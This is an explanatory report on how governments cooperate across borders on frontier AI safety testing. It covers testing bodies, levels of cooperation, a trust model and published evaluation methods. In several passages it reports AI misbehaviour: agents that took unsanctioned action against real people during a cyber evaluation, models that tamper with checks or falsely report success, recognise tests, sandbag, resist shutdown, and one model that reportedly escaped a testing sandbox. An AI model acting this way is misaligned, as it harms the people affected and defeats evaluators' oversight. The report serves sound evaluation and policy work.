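# Levels of cross-border cooperation on frontier AI safety testing

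## What is tested, who tests it, and the five levels of cooperation

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. A safety test, also called an evaluation, is a structured procedure that measures what such a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies test their own models before release, and since late 2023 some governments have run tests too, through institutes or offices created for the purpose. These bodies also cooperate across borders. This can be as simple as reading a method that a foreign institute has posted online, and could in principle extend to accepting a foreign result instead of running one's own test. How far two states can cooperate depends on how much each has to trust the other, what each gives in return, what each can check, and whether either can back out later.

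### What a safety test is

In most tests, researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains for a general audience. The tests differ in what researchers are looking for.

A capability test measures a model's skills, including those nobody wants it to have. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tasks. One task is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated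 network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a completed attack is evidence of what the model could do against small, badly protected systems, but much weaker evidence of what it could do against a bank.

A behaviour test measures what a model is inclined to do. A tester might give an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) a programming job that ends in a check it cannot honestly pass, then count the runs in which it tampers with the check or falsely reports success. One problem is that a model may notice the test and behave better because of it. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about this, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe no one is watching.

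A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections stop misuse. In the Kimi K3 assessment, testers asked the model to develop attack code, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the American testing body, instead uses realistic, ambiguous questions that either a materials chemist or a poisoner might ask. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models mostly answered even the questions they themselves had marked as open to misuse. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risks were high relative to the benefits, but they found no such link.

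Each of these tests requires a model, test items, elicitation and scoring, all of which affect how useful the result is to someone in another country.

Adequate access to a model can be hard to get. To measure the most a model can do, testers want a version without safeguards, because a refusal and an inability get the same score. Developers frequently give the American testing body such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Testers also want enough time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra but got four. Under a voluntary standard in the field, testers usually need 20 or more.

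The test items should be new to the model. If they or close copies were in its training data, its score goes up without any gain in ability, which testers call contamination. Scale kept the DualChem questions private to avoid this.

Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and tuning a tester uses to bring out what a model can do, and how long the model may keep trying. The Kimi K3 figures are for a limit of 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Another institute could well find the model less capable if it used the same simulated network with a lower token limit.

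The scoring method can change a minister's impression of a model just as much. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate milestones. But Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

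Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. This is true of domestic results too, but the body that ran the test at least knows the settings.

### The testing bodies

Most cross-border practice takes place through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a refocusing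 on the science of measurement. The Network had the same members when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and continued to outline good practice for evaluations (UK AISI, 2026).

The ten differ greatly as testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had evaluated 16 models by early 2025. At that time, the EU's AI Office had not carried out its own technical evaluation. Unlike UK AISI, the Office is also a regulator and can investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act.

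The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign of the new priority on innovation. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The background to the latest change is a presidential order telling federal agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

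NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre leads unclassified tests for national security risks, above all in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. It assesses the models of "adversaries", including for hidden backdoors. It also represents American interests abroad, guards against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and works for US dominance of international standards. A foreign institute that exchanges findings with the centre is therefore dealing with both a scientific partner and an advocate for American trade interests.

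The centre is also small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Office of Senator Budd (2026) had already written to the White House in June about reports of an instruction to stop publishing test findings. "Stopped" slightly overstates it, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, after that letter, and on 24 November the centre released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. But the assessment is about a Chinese product and the draft is about method, so neither would tell a foreign government much about the safety of the next American model.

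The centre is underfunded, but under agreements of May 2026 it can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Few other governments can get this access from American companies on their own, which is a large part of why the centre is worth cooperating with.

China is outside the Network. Its self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, as of June 2025, the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to have the structure for testing frontier models independently.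 Its leaders credibly claimed the government's support, though the exact relationship was unclear. If that is still true, American or British testers could use the association as a diplomatic contact but would have to approach its member institutions one by one to work on testing. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on little beyond a dialogue in 2026.

### Why a state would want foreign results

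Models cross borders more easily than almost anything else that governments test. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers needed to run a model, so publishing them would let anyone in any country run Kimi K3 on their own machines. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK institute, said in the UK government's announcement that companies develop and deploy these systems globally, so the evaluation of them has to be global as well.

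Testing also requires staff, computing power and, above all, access to models, which is scarce. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If three institutes all spend that time on the same hacking test, none of them will have tested for biological risks. Sharing results would let them divide the work, provided each trusts the others' results.

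Accidents can also cross borders. Singer and his co-authors say that China's AI sector could cause harm abroad if its systems help someone develop dangerous pathogens or escape human control, and the same is true of America's. Tests can also affect outsiders. UK AISI disclosed in an incident report that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Governments therefore have an interest in how carefully other countries test, as well as in what those tests find.

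In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, a further appeal from Paris proposed a public directory of non-sensitive test results. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French communiqué included no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. There is demand for foreign test results, but nobody has settled what form they should take.

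### The five levels

The possible forms of cooperation differ in what crosses the border, from a document at the lightest level to a legal effect at the heaviest. One such document is the consensus on automated evaluations from the Network's San Diego meeting, which NIST (2026) describes as preliminary.

| Level | What crosses the border | Who acts | Real or historical instance |
|---|---|---|---|
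| Published methods | Documents and code that explain how to run a test | The publishing body; anyone may read | The Network's consensus on automated evaluations, early 2026 |
| Observer exchanges | People, who watch a foreign test and take home what they saw | A host and a visiting body | No known case for frontier AI. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests on site |
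| Parallel tests | A common test design, then each side's results | Two or more bodies, each running the test itself | The Network's joint testing exercises |
| Shared reference datasets | Test items with agreed scoring, usually secret | The body that builds the set and every body that uses it | No known case across borders. DualChem is a domestic one, between a government and a company |
| Recognition of equivalence | Legal or administrative force: the foreign result counts at home | Governments and regulators, relying on their testing bodies | No known case for frontier AI. OECD countries have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals since 1981 |

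This order is a tool for analysis. No government or international body uses it, and states don't have to go through the levels in sequence. The levels run roughly from what a state can do alone to what binds it to another state's judgement. The order is only rough because a host that lets foreign observers watch its tests may well expose more than one that runs a parallel test and shares only a page of scores, although parallel tests are higher in the table.

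Real cases can also be hard to assign to a level. The British and American bodies call their Kimi K3 work a joint evaluation and published a single set of figures. A strictly parallel test needs two separate runs, so that comparing the results can expose a mistake. If one team ran the simulated network and the other only signed the report, the second team was trusting the first team's results.

### How the Oxford scheme differs

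*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the AI governance initiative at Oxford, sorts possible joint work between the EU AI Office and the UK institute into four graded kinds of engagement. In collaboration, the two work on one problem as a team. In coordination, each adapts its own activities to the other's to avoid duplication and keep results compatible. In communication, they exchange information without expecting each other to change course. In separation, they deliberately work independently.

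The brief assigns a level of cooperation to each function. It puts risk monitoring and incident reporting under communication because the two bodies have different mandates and may define "incident" differently. They would share only what domestic reporting finds, with a guide to the definitions. Standards and preparation for international summits go under collaboration. Evaluations go mostly under coordination, with agreed metrics and a policy on who tests which system, though the brief proposes adding joint testing once the AI Office has a technical team. Pre-deployment tests on sensitive national security threats go under separation because each additional recipient of the information makes a leak more likely.

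This is a more practical guide than the five levels for an official with a list of tasks, but it has a different starting point. Thurnherr and colleagues start from a pair of friendly institutions and ask how closely they should work on each task. The five levels start from one activity, testing, and don't assume that the partner is a friend, so the two schemes disagree in places. The brief classes duplicating another body's interpretation of a test as separation. Here, a parallel test, which is duplication by agreement, counts as a fairly demanding form of cooperation, because states that doubt each other need the second run to believe the first. The brief also lists mutual recognition of results as a single entry under collaboration, next to joint testing. Here it has its own level, because it is the only form in which a government gives up its own test and acts on someone else's.

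The brief recommends close collaboration where the matter is minimally sensitive and raises no information security concern. Dangerous-capability tests, the first priority in the American centre's mandate, fail that condition almost by definition. Under this scheme, even London and Brussels would therefore cooperate least on the tests where a wrong result would do the most harm.

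## How to measure the trust, reciprocity and verification a level demands

Even friendly governments have reason to run their most sensitive tests separately, because a leak could do more harm than the cooperation does good. A state can't know beforehand whether its partner will leak, so it has to guess. How sure it needs to be that the partner won't leak depends on what it could gain from cooperating and lose from a leak.

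A simple model makes this more exact. It is illustrative: nobody has measured these quantities for AI testing, and all the numbers here are invented. Suppose a state is deciding whether to enter one of the five levels with a particular partner. If the partner acts in good faith, the state gains a benefit *b*, such as a test it no longer has to run itself. If the partner acts in bad faith, for instance by leaking test items or reporting false results, the state suffers a loss *l*. Staying out brings neither gain nor loss. If *p* is the probability of good faith, entering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and this is above zero when

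*p* > *l* / (*b* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the partner's good faith at which the level is worth entering. It depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. With *b* = 1 and *l* = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80, so a state that thinks its partner is 70% likely to be honest should not enter. If the loss is only a quarter of the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.20, and the level may be worth entering even with a distrusted rival.

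Reciprocity matters because each side has its own threshold. A country with a large testing body and early access to models might gain only 0.5 from a less experienced partner and risk 4, which puts its threshold at 0.89. The partner might gain 3 and risk 1, which puts its threshold at 0.25. The junior partner will want the deal, but the senior one probably won't unless the junior partner offers something else of value, such as test items in a language the senior partner's staff don't speak. Timing also matters, because if one side hands over its material first, the other can look at it before deciding whether to give anything back.

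The assumption that staying out does no harm favors caution. If two countries don't compare results and both miss a dangerous model, staying apart has harmed them. If that harm is *c*, the threshold becomes (*l* − *c*)/(*b* + *l*). With *c* = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, it drops from 0.80 to 0.60. People who agree on how trustworthy a rival is may therefore still disagree about cooperating with it, because they differ on how dangerous it is to do nothing.

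### When detection can replace trust

If verification detects bad faith with probability *d*, and the state can then recover a share *r* of the loss, the expected loss from a bad-faith partner falls from *l* to *l*(1 − *dr*). This value replaces *l* in the threshold.

With *b* = 1, *l* = 4, *d* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.8, the loss becomes 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6 and the threshold becomes 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. The partner who is 70% likely to be honest now meets the threshold. But if *r* is 0, the loss is 4 again and the threshold returns to 0.80, even if the state catches every cheat.

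Detection after the fact replaces trust only where the loss is recoverable. A state that catches a foreign tester reporting a false result can run the test itself and reverse any decision it based on the result, with some delay and perhaps some embarrassment. A state that discovers a leak of its secret test questions can write new ones with some effort. But a rival that has learned a better way to draw out a model's abilities keeps that knowledge even if it is caught, so detection helps little. Technical means of checking a result without receiving the model instead reduce what a state hands over, which makes *l* smaller.

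The economist Thomas Schelling described an important exception in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Many agreements hold, he argued, only because cheating would destroy future agreements worth more than the immediate gain. Suppose a partner could gain *g* by cheating now, would be caught with probability *d*, and would then lose later cooperation worth *V*. Honesty is the better choice for the partner when *dV* is larger than *g*. With *g* = 2 and *d* = 0.75, *V* has to be above about 2.7. The threshold is still 0.80 if the loss is unrecoverable, but the partner is now more likely to meet it, because "good faith" here only requires honest behavior, whatever the motive.

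This exception applies only when both sides value future cooperation. A government has little to lose by cheating if it expects its successor to end the cooperation anyway, or if it believes a short-lived lead in AI will settle the rivalry.

An agreement also needs to cover behaviour that someone can observe. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", a promise nobody can check. He suggests writing the bargain in terms of something observable, even if that isn't what the parties care about. Two testing bodies would gain little from promising each other to test thoroughly. It would be more useful to promise to run a named test with a fixed token limit and hand over the logs.

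### Starting small

Schelling also explained how parties who don't trust each other might begin to cooperate. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and since both know this, neither wants to pay first. If they divide their donations into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment at a time.

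In the model, dividing an exchange lowers the threshold because the state can stop partway. Without that option the threshold stays the same, since a tenth of the exchange carries a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the loss. If a bad-faith partner cheats in the first tenth and the state catches it and stops, the state loses 0.4 instead of 4. An honest partner would still bring the full benefit of 1 by the end, so the threshold is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. If the state catches the cheat only three times in four, the threshold is about 0.57. Both figures hold even if nothing is recoverable, because detection protects the nine tenths that the state hasn't handed over yet.

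Schelling suggested that when a matter is hard to divide, the parties look for minor items to negotiate for "practice", so that each side can show that it understands the value of good faith. He warned that adversaries such as East and West in the 1950s would lose this chance to practise if the minor items became attached to the big dispute, because willingness to settle them would then look like eagerness to settle everything. An exchange of test methods would run into this problem if it became a bargaining chip in trade talks.

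The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed to begin without any agreement. He observed that each side in the Cold War already copied the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told a student meeting that every move brought a matching military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". He thought the other side might copy conciliatory moves too. He called the strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and published it as a book in 1962.

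Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American Northwest, quotes six of Osgood's rules. A state should announce each step publicly before taking it, say that the step is part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some way. It should spread its steps over different fields, such as science, law and trade. It should keep going for a considerable time even if no response comes, but raise the risk only as far as the other side reciprocates. Osgood therefore asks for less reciprocity at the start than Schelling does. The initiator accepts that it may take several steps and get nothing in return, which is sensible only if it gives up little with each one.

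The usual evidence that this approach can work is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Within five days Khrushchev had ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests soon followed. By autumn the process was stalling. West Germany and other allies were objecting, an election year was near, and the Soviets had begun to offer their own initiatives, which Washington felt it had to answer. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose analysis the magazine draws on, thought the administration feared losing control. Matthew Bunn, in Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), replies that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. IAI's *Just GRIT and Bear It* lists President George H. W. Bush as a later user of the approach.

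It is less clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech and that he hadn't heard of GRIT himself until much later. Both governments had also just been through the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave them a strong reason to reduce tension anyway. The case is decent evidence that one unilateral step can draw a response, but weak evidence for the full six-rule programme. It may also make the prospects for AI look better than they are, because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but they have no comparable way to notice that a testing body is holding back results.

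### Whether a cheap first step reveals anything

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) formally models a relationship in which two partners jointly choose the stakes and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray, without knowing the other's type. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, studies the most efficient ways for such a relationship to run. In these, the stakes generally start low and grow, good and bad types separate quickly, and cooperation between two good types is viable however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

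That last result seems to imply that no level of distrust rules out cooperation. The arithmetic above helps explain why, since a bad partner can take less when the first step is smaller. But this assumes that the bad partner cheats early. A research project listed in Grantome, a database of grants, makes the same assumption when it suggests that low early stakes may induce a party with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat at once. The project gives arms-reduction treaties as an example, since huge ones are rarely agreed quickly.

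The main objection to starting small is that a small first step reveals little, because a partner who plans to cheat later gives up little by behaving well at first. Suppose the bad partner behaves well in the opening tenth and then cheats on the remaining nine. The state gains 0.1 from the opening step and then loses 3.6, so the threshold is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78, only slightly below the original 0.80. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, a study of an official who divides a project into stages for an agent of unknown character, finds that making the first stage smaller even strengthens the bad agent's incentive to build a good reputation before the larger stages.

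One answer is to let the stakes grow slowly. If the exchange has steps of 10% and 90%, a cheat who waits can take nine times as much. If the steps are 45% and 55%, waiting gains the cheat only about a fifth more, so it may prefer to cheat now rather than count on a second round. But the first step then exposes nearly half of the total. With several rounds, each slightly larger than the last, the exchange can start low and still avoid a big jump. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson used a two-round version of this in the laboratory experiment in *Starting Small* (2016). Their participants twice played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. In their theory, the second round should have larger stakes than the first, "but not too much larger".

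The other reply is that the first step should be risky enough to separate honest partners from dishonest ones. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) worked out that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that a state initially thinks its partner is 50% likely to be honest. If 90% of honest partners and 80% of dishonest ones would take a certain step, seeing the partner take it raises the estimate only to 53%. If only 20% of dishonest partners would take it, the estimate rises to 82%, just above the threshold of 0.80. Agreeing on a glossary of testing terms reveals little about a partner's honesty, but inviting foreign testers to examine a leading domestic model would reveal much more, since a government with something to hide would hesitate to do so.

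An honest government might also hesitate, for fear that the visitors would steal secrets. Theorists disagree about how often this happens. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe one camp that thinks states must always assume the worst about each other, and another that thinks well-meaning states can always find a signal that sacrifices enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to send. For AI testing, the second camp would have to identify a signal that a well-meaning rival could send without giving away its best model or its defences, and on some topics there may be no such signal.

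### What rivals can lose

So far the loss *l* has been a single number. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss into four risks.

Some safety work, such as training a model on human feedback, also makes AI more useful, so it can raise capabilities everywhere. A state that wanted a capability only for itself would count this as a loss. Cooperation can also help a rival more than it helps the state itself, which matters most to whoever is ahead. It can expose secrets outside AI, because researchers may need to know a country's digital infrastructure in detail to estimate what an AI model could do to it. Finally, it can give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software.

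Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of safety research against these risks. They use "verification" to mean research into ways of confirming claims about an AI system or its computing resources. "Protocols" are written procedures and best practices, and "infrastructure" covers shared software and computing power.

| Area | Advances AI capabilities globally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Opens the way to harmful action |
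|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't say that rivals should avoid the harder two. Protocols score best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Even there, states and companies have sometimes used standard-setting to push their own interests.

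Testing scores worse partly because a developer can use a tester's elicitation techniques to improve its own product. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" helps evaluators, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. Someone trying to create a dangerous ability can also use a precise test for it to measure their progress. Tests of cyber, chemical or biological risks involve specialist knowledge that a government may not want to share at all.

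But the single row for evaluations covers very different activities. Jointly writing a benchmark carries limited risk of sabotage, according to Bucknall and colleagues, whereas a joint test may give the rival privileged access to the model and to the systems that run the test. They think it unlikely that a rival could abuse this access completely undetected, which in the model means a high *d*. Detection is reassuring if the rival has tampered with a result, which the other side can correct, but much less so if the rival has copied something. The subject of the test also matters. Two rivals could test whether models produce false or biased content without revealing much about their weapons or their networks.

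Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and argued for them area by area. The ratings cover only the risks of cooperation, because the paper deliberately leaves the specific benefits to later work. A moderate risk could still be worth taking for a large benefit, and cooperation with minimal risk could be a waste of time if it achieved almost nothing.

Design can also reduce the loss. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, countries agreed in advance on a fixed resolution for the sensors. The observed country could inspect the plane before the flight, or supply its own. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much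 about the weapons. A testing body could likewise agree beforehand on what its partner sees, and begin with methods useful to both sides that reveal little.

Some evidence on the benefits comes from China and the United States. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy, and the concerns with clear overlap included transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Both countries might therefore gain from tests of reliability, which need not touch on military secrets. But shared concern in policy documents doesn't show that either government would benefit enough to take risks. The documents were also collected in April 2024, before the Trump administration revoked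 the Biden order on AI that supplied much of the American side of the comparison.

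## Publishing test methods

Among the areas of safety work that Bucknall and colleagues rated, written procedures are the least risky for rivals to cooperate on. A testing body can share them without dealing with a partner, by putting a document or code online for any foreign institute to read. This helps more when the published material includes more of the method, but testing bodies have good reasons to leave parts out.

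### What a published method contains

Suppose a testing body has written 200 questions to find out whether a model could help someone fix a failed chemical synthesis. To interpret the score, a foreign reader needs to know the test's objective, because ranking models calls for different questions than warning ministers about misuse. The reader also needs to know the construct, the concept that the score should represent. If the questions use dense technical English, a low score could result from the model's weak reading as well as from weak chemistry. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for people who run tests, recommends defining the construct precisely beforehand, stating what it excludes, and measuring its components separately.

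A description of the test items should cover their format, language and age. Age matters because the right answers to some questions change over time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the country's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a question about who Canada's current prime minister is.

The account of elicitation covers the prompts, how much reasoning the tester allowed, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It should also name the company whose servers ran the model, because providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may compress the model or limit how much text it can take in.

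Scoring rules can greatly change a model's result. If a model gets five attempts at a question and solves it once, it scores 100% on that question when one success is enough, 20% when the tester averages the attempts, and 0% when most attempts have to succeed.

Finally, the reader needs to know how uncertain the score is. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. With a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89% (a 95% confidence interval). A second model with 87 correct answers may therefore be no better.

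This uncertainty grows if testers follow another of the Network's recommendations and adjust prompts on one set of questions but calculate the reported score on another. The Network considers mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting from a rule of thumb of 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Only 40 to 60 of the 200 chemistry questions would then count toward the score. A model that got 41 out of 50 right would score 82%, with a range of about 69% to 90%. Readers who see only the 82% can't tell how many questions it is based on.

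### What testing bodies hold back

ISED wants testers to be as open as possible by default, but makes exceptions for hazardous datasets, techniques that got past a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. A test on biological weapons might need an answer key that would itself be a manual for making the weapons. ISED suggests that testers then publish how they built and checked the key, perhaps with some invented sample questions.

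The level of detail also depends on the recipient. Under ISED's proposal, developers may receive detailed findings about their own models so that they can fix the weaknesses. Network members could receive, through secure channels, methods for getting past safeguards. The public would get a general description. Chinese testers would therefore get the public version, while British testers could get much more from Canada in private.

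The United States is withholding more than this on cyber risk. The White House discussed a framework for evaluating frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. But it does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Semafor's commentator concedes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods and that secrecy does not inspire confidence, but suspects there isn't much of a method to hide yet. The commentator also points out that a government would want to keep early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.

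The published part of a dangerous-capability test's method often gives readers enough detail to judge whether the design is sensible, but not enough to repeat the test and get the same score.

### What the Network agreed, and what it left out

The Network published its first points of consensus in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Testers should state their objective before they begin and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, at least in principle. They should decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its everyday performance. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. Non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings. Results should include uncertainty estimates and reflect realistic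 conditions. Testers should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but the members left five harder questions open. They did not settle whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. The question that matters most for publishing methods is what information testers should share and what they should withhold, and even these friendly governments had not agreed on an answer.

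The July 2026 guidance turns part of the consensus into instructions. It advises testers to begin with small trial runs, keep full logs, and record the exact versions of the model and the code. If software grades the answers, testers should compare a sample of its grades with human judgement. They should look for signs that the model cheated, for example by searching for the answers online, or that it recognised the test. They should also compare their results with the developer's own scores, because a large gap may mean they tested a badly configured copy.

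The guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers, and is written for testers using an existing test. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need specialist expertise, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or how to interpret the results.

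These exclusions cover most of what governments worry about. The Network excludes agent tests, such as the simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 attacked, and it excludes refusal tests, such as DualChem, even when software can run them. The Network notes that many of the recommended practices would still be useful for agent tests. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, both measure a score of 60%, and disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

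The topic suits the guidance's intended readers, companies and nonprofits that test models for others, because the Network expects automated evaluations to be among the first that newcomers run. Individual members have also taken up some of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes posts from Singapore on testing whole systems, Canada on what to share, and France on priorities. The French institute recommends first working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Each post gives one institute's view. The Network plans to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

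Much of the July guidance is based on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which the American testing body, then called CAISI, released as a draft for public comment in early 2026. NIST cited that draft when it described the Network's February consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts. The July guidance takes three design principles from the draft: comparable results, test conditions that resemble real use, and cost control. It also repeatedly refers readers to the draft for more detail and adds more specific advice for outside testers, especially on elicitation.

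In July the Network still cited NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. The ten members' guidance therefore depends partly on a text that only one of them, NIST, can revise. NIST has also said openly that it wants CAISI's work in the Network to promote technical practices that "reflect American values" and to counter authoritarian influence. A Chinese tester could still use the advice on confidence intervals, but the Chinese government would have an obvious reason not to endorse the document.

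### What China publishes

China's closest equivalent is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026 after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The document includes a full English version, so TC260 presumably wants foreigners to read it.

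TC260 divides the risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and wider effects on society, including a loss of human control. Some of the content would be familiar to any member of the Network, such as the warning that models may deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. TC260 cites reports of models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports a similar case, in which researchers said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed a UK AISI sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

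Other parts would be harder for Washington to accept. TC260 classes some countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software as an inherent AI safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, concludes that the two countries are entering negotiations with different definitions of the threat.

The framework helps more with deciding what to test than with how to test it. It has chapters on risks, countermeasures and governance, and guidelines for developers and users, but none devoted to running tests. It is also nonbinding. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access. China does have binding rules, such as its measures on generative AI services, which let regulators inspect training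 data and algorithms. It has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agent safety, which may have to describe tests more specifically because developers would need to show that they comply.

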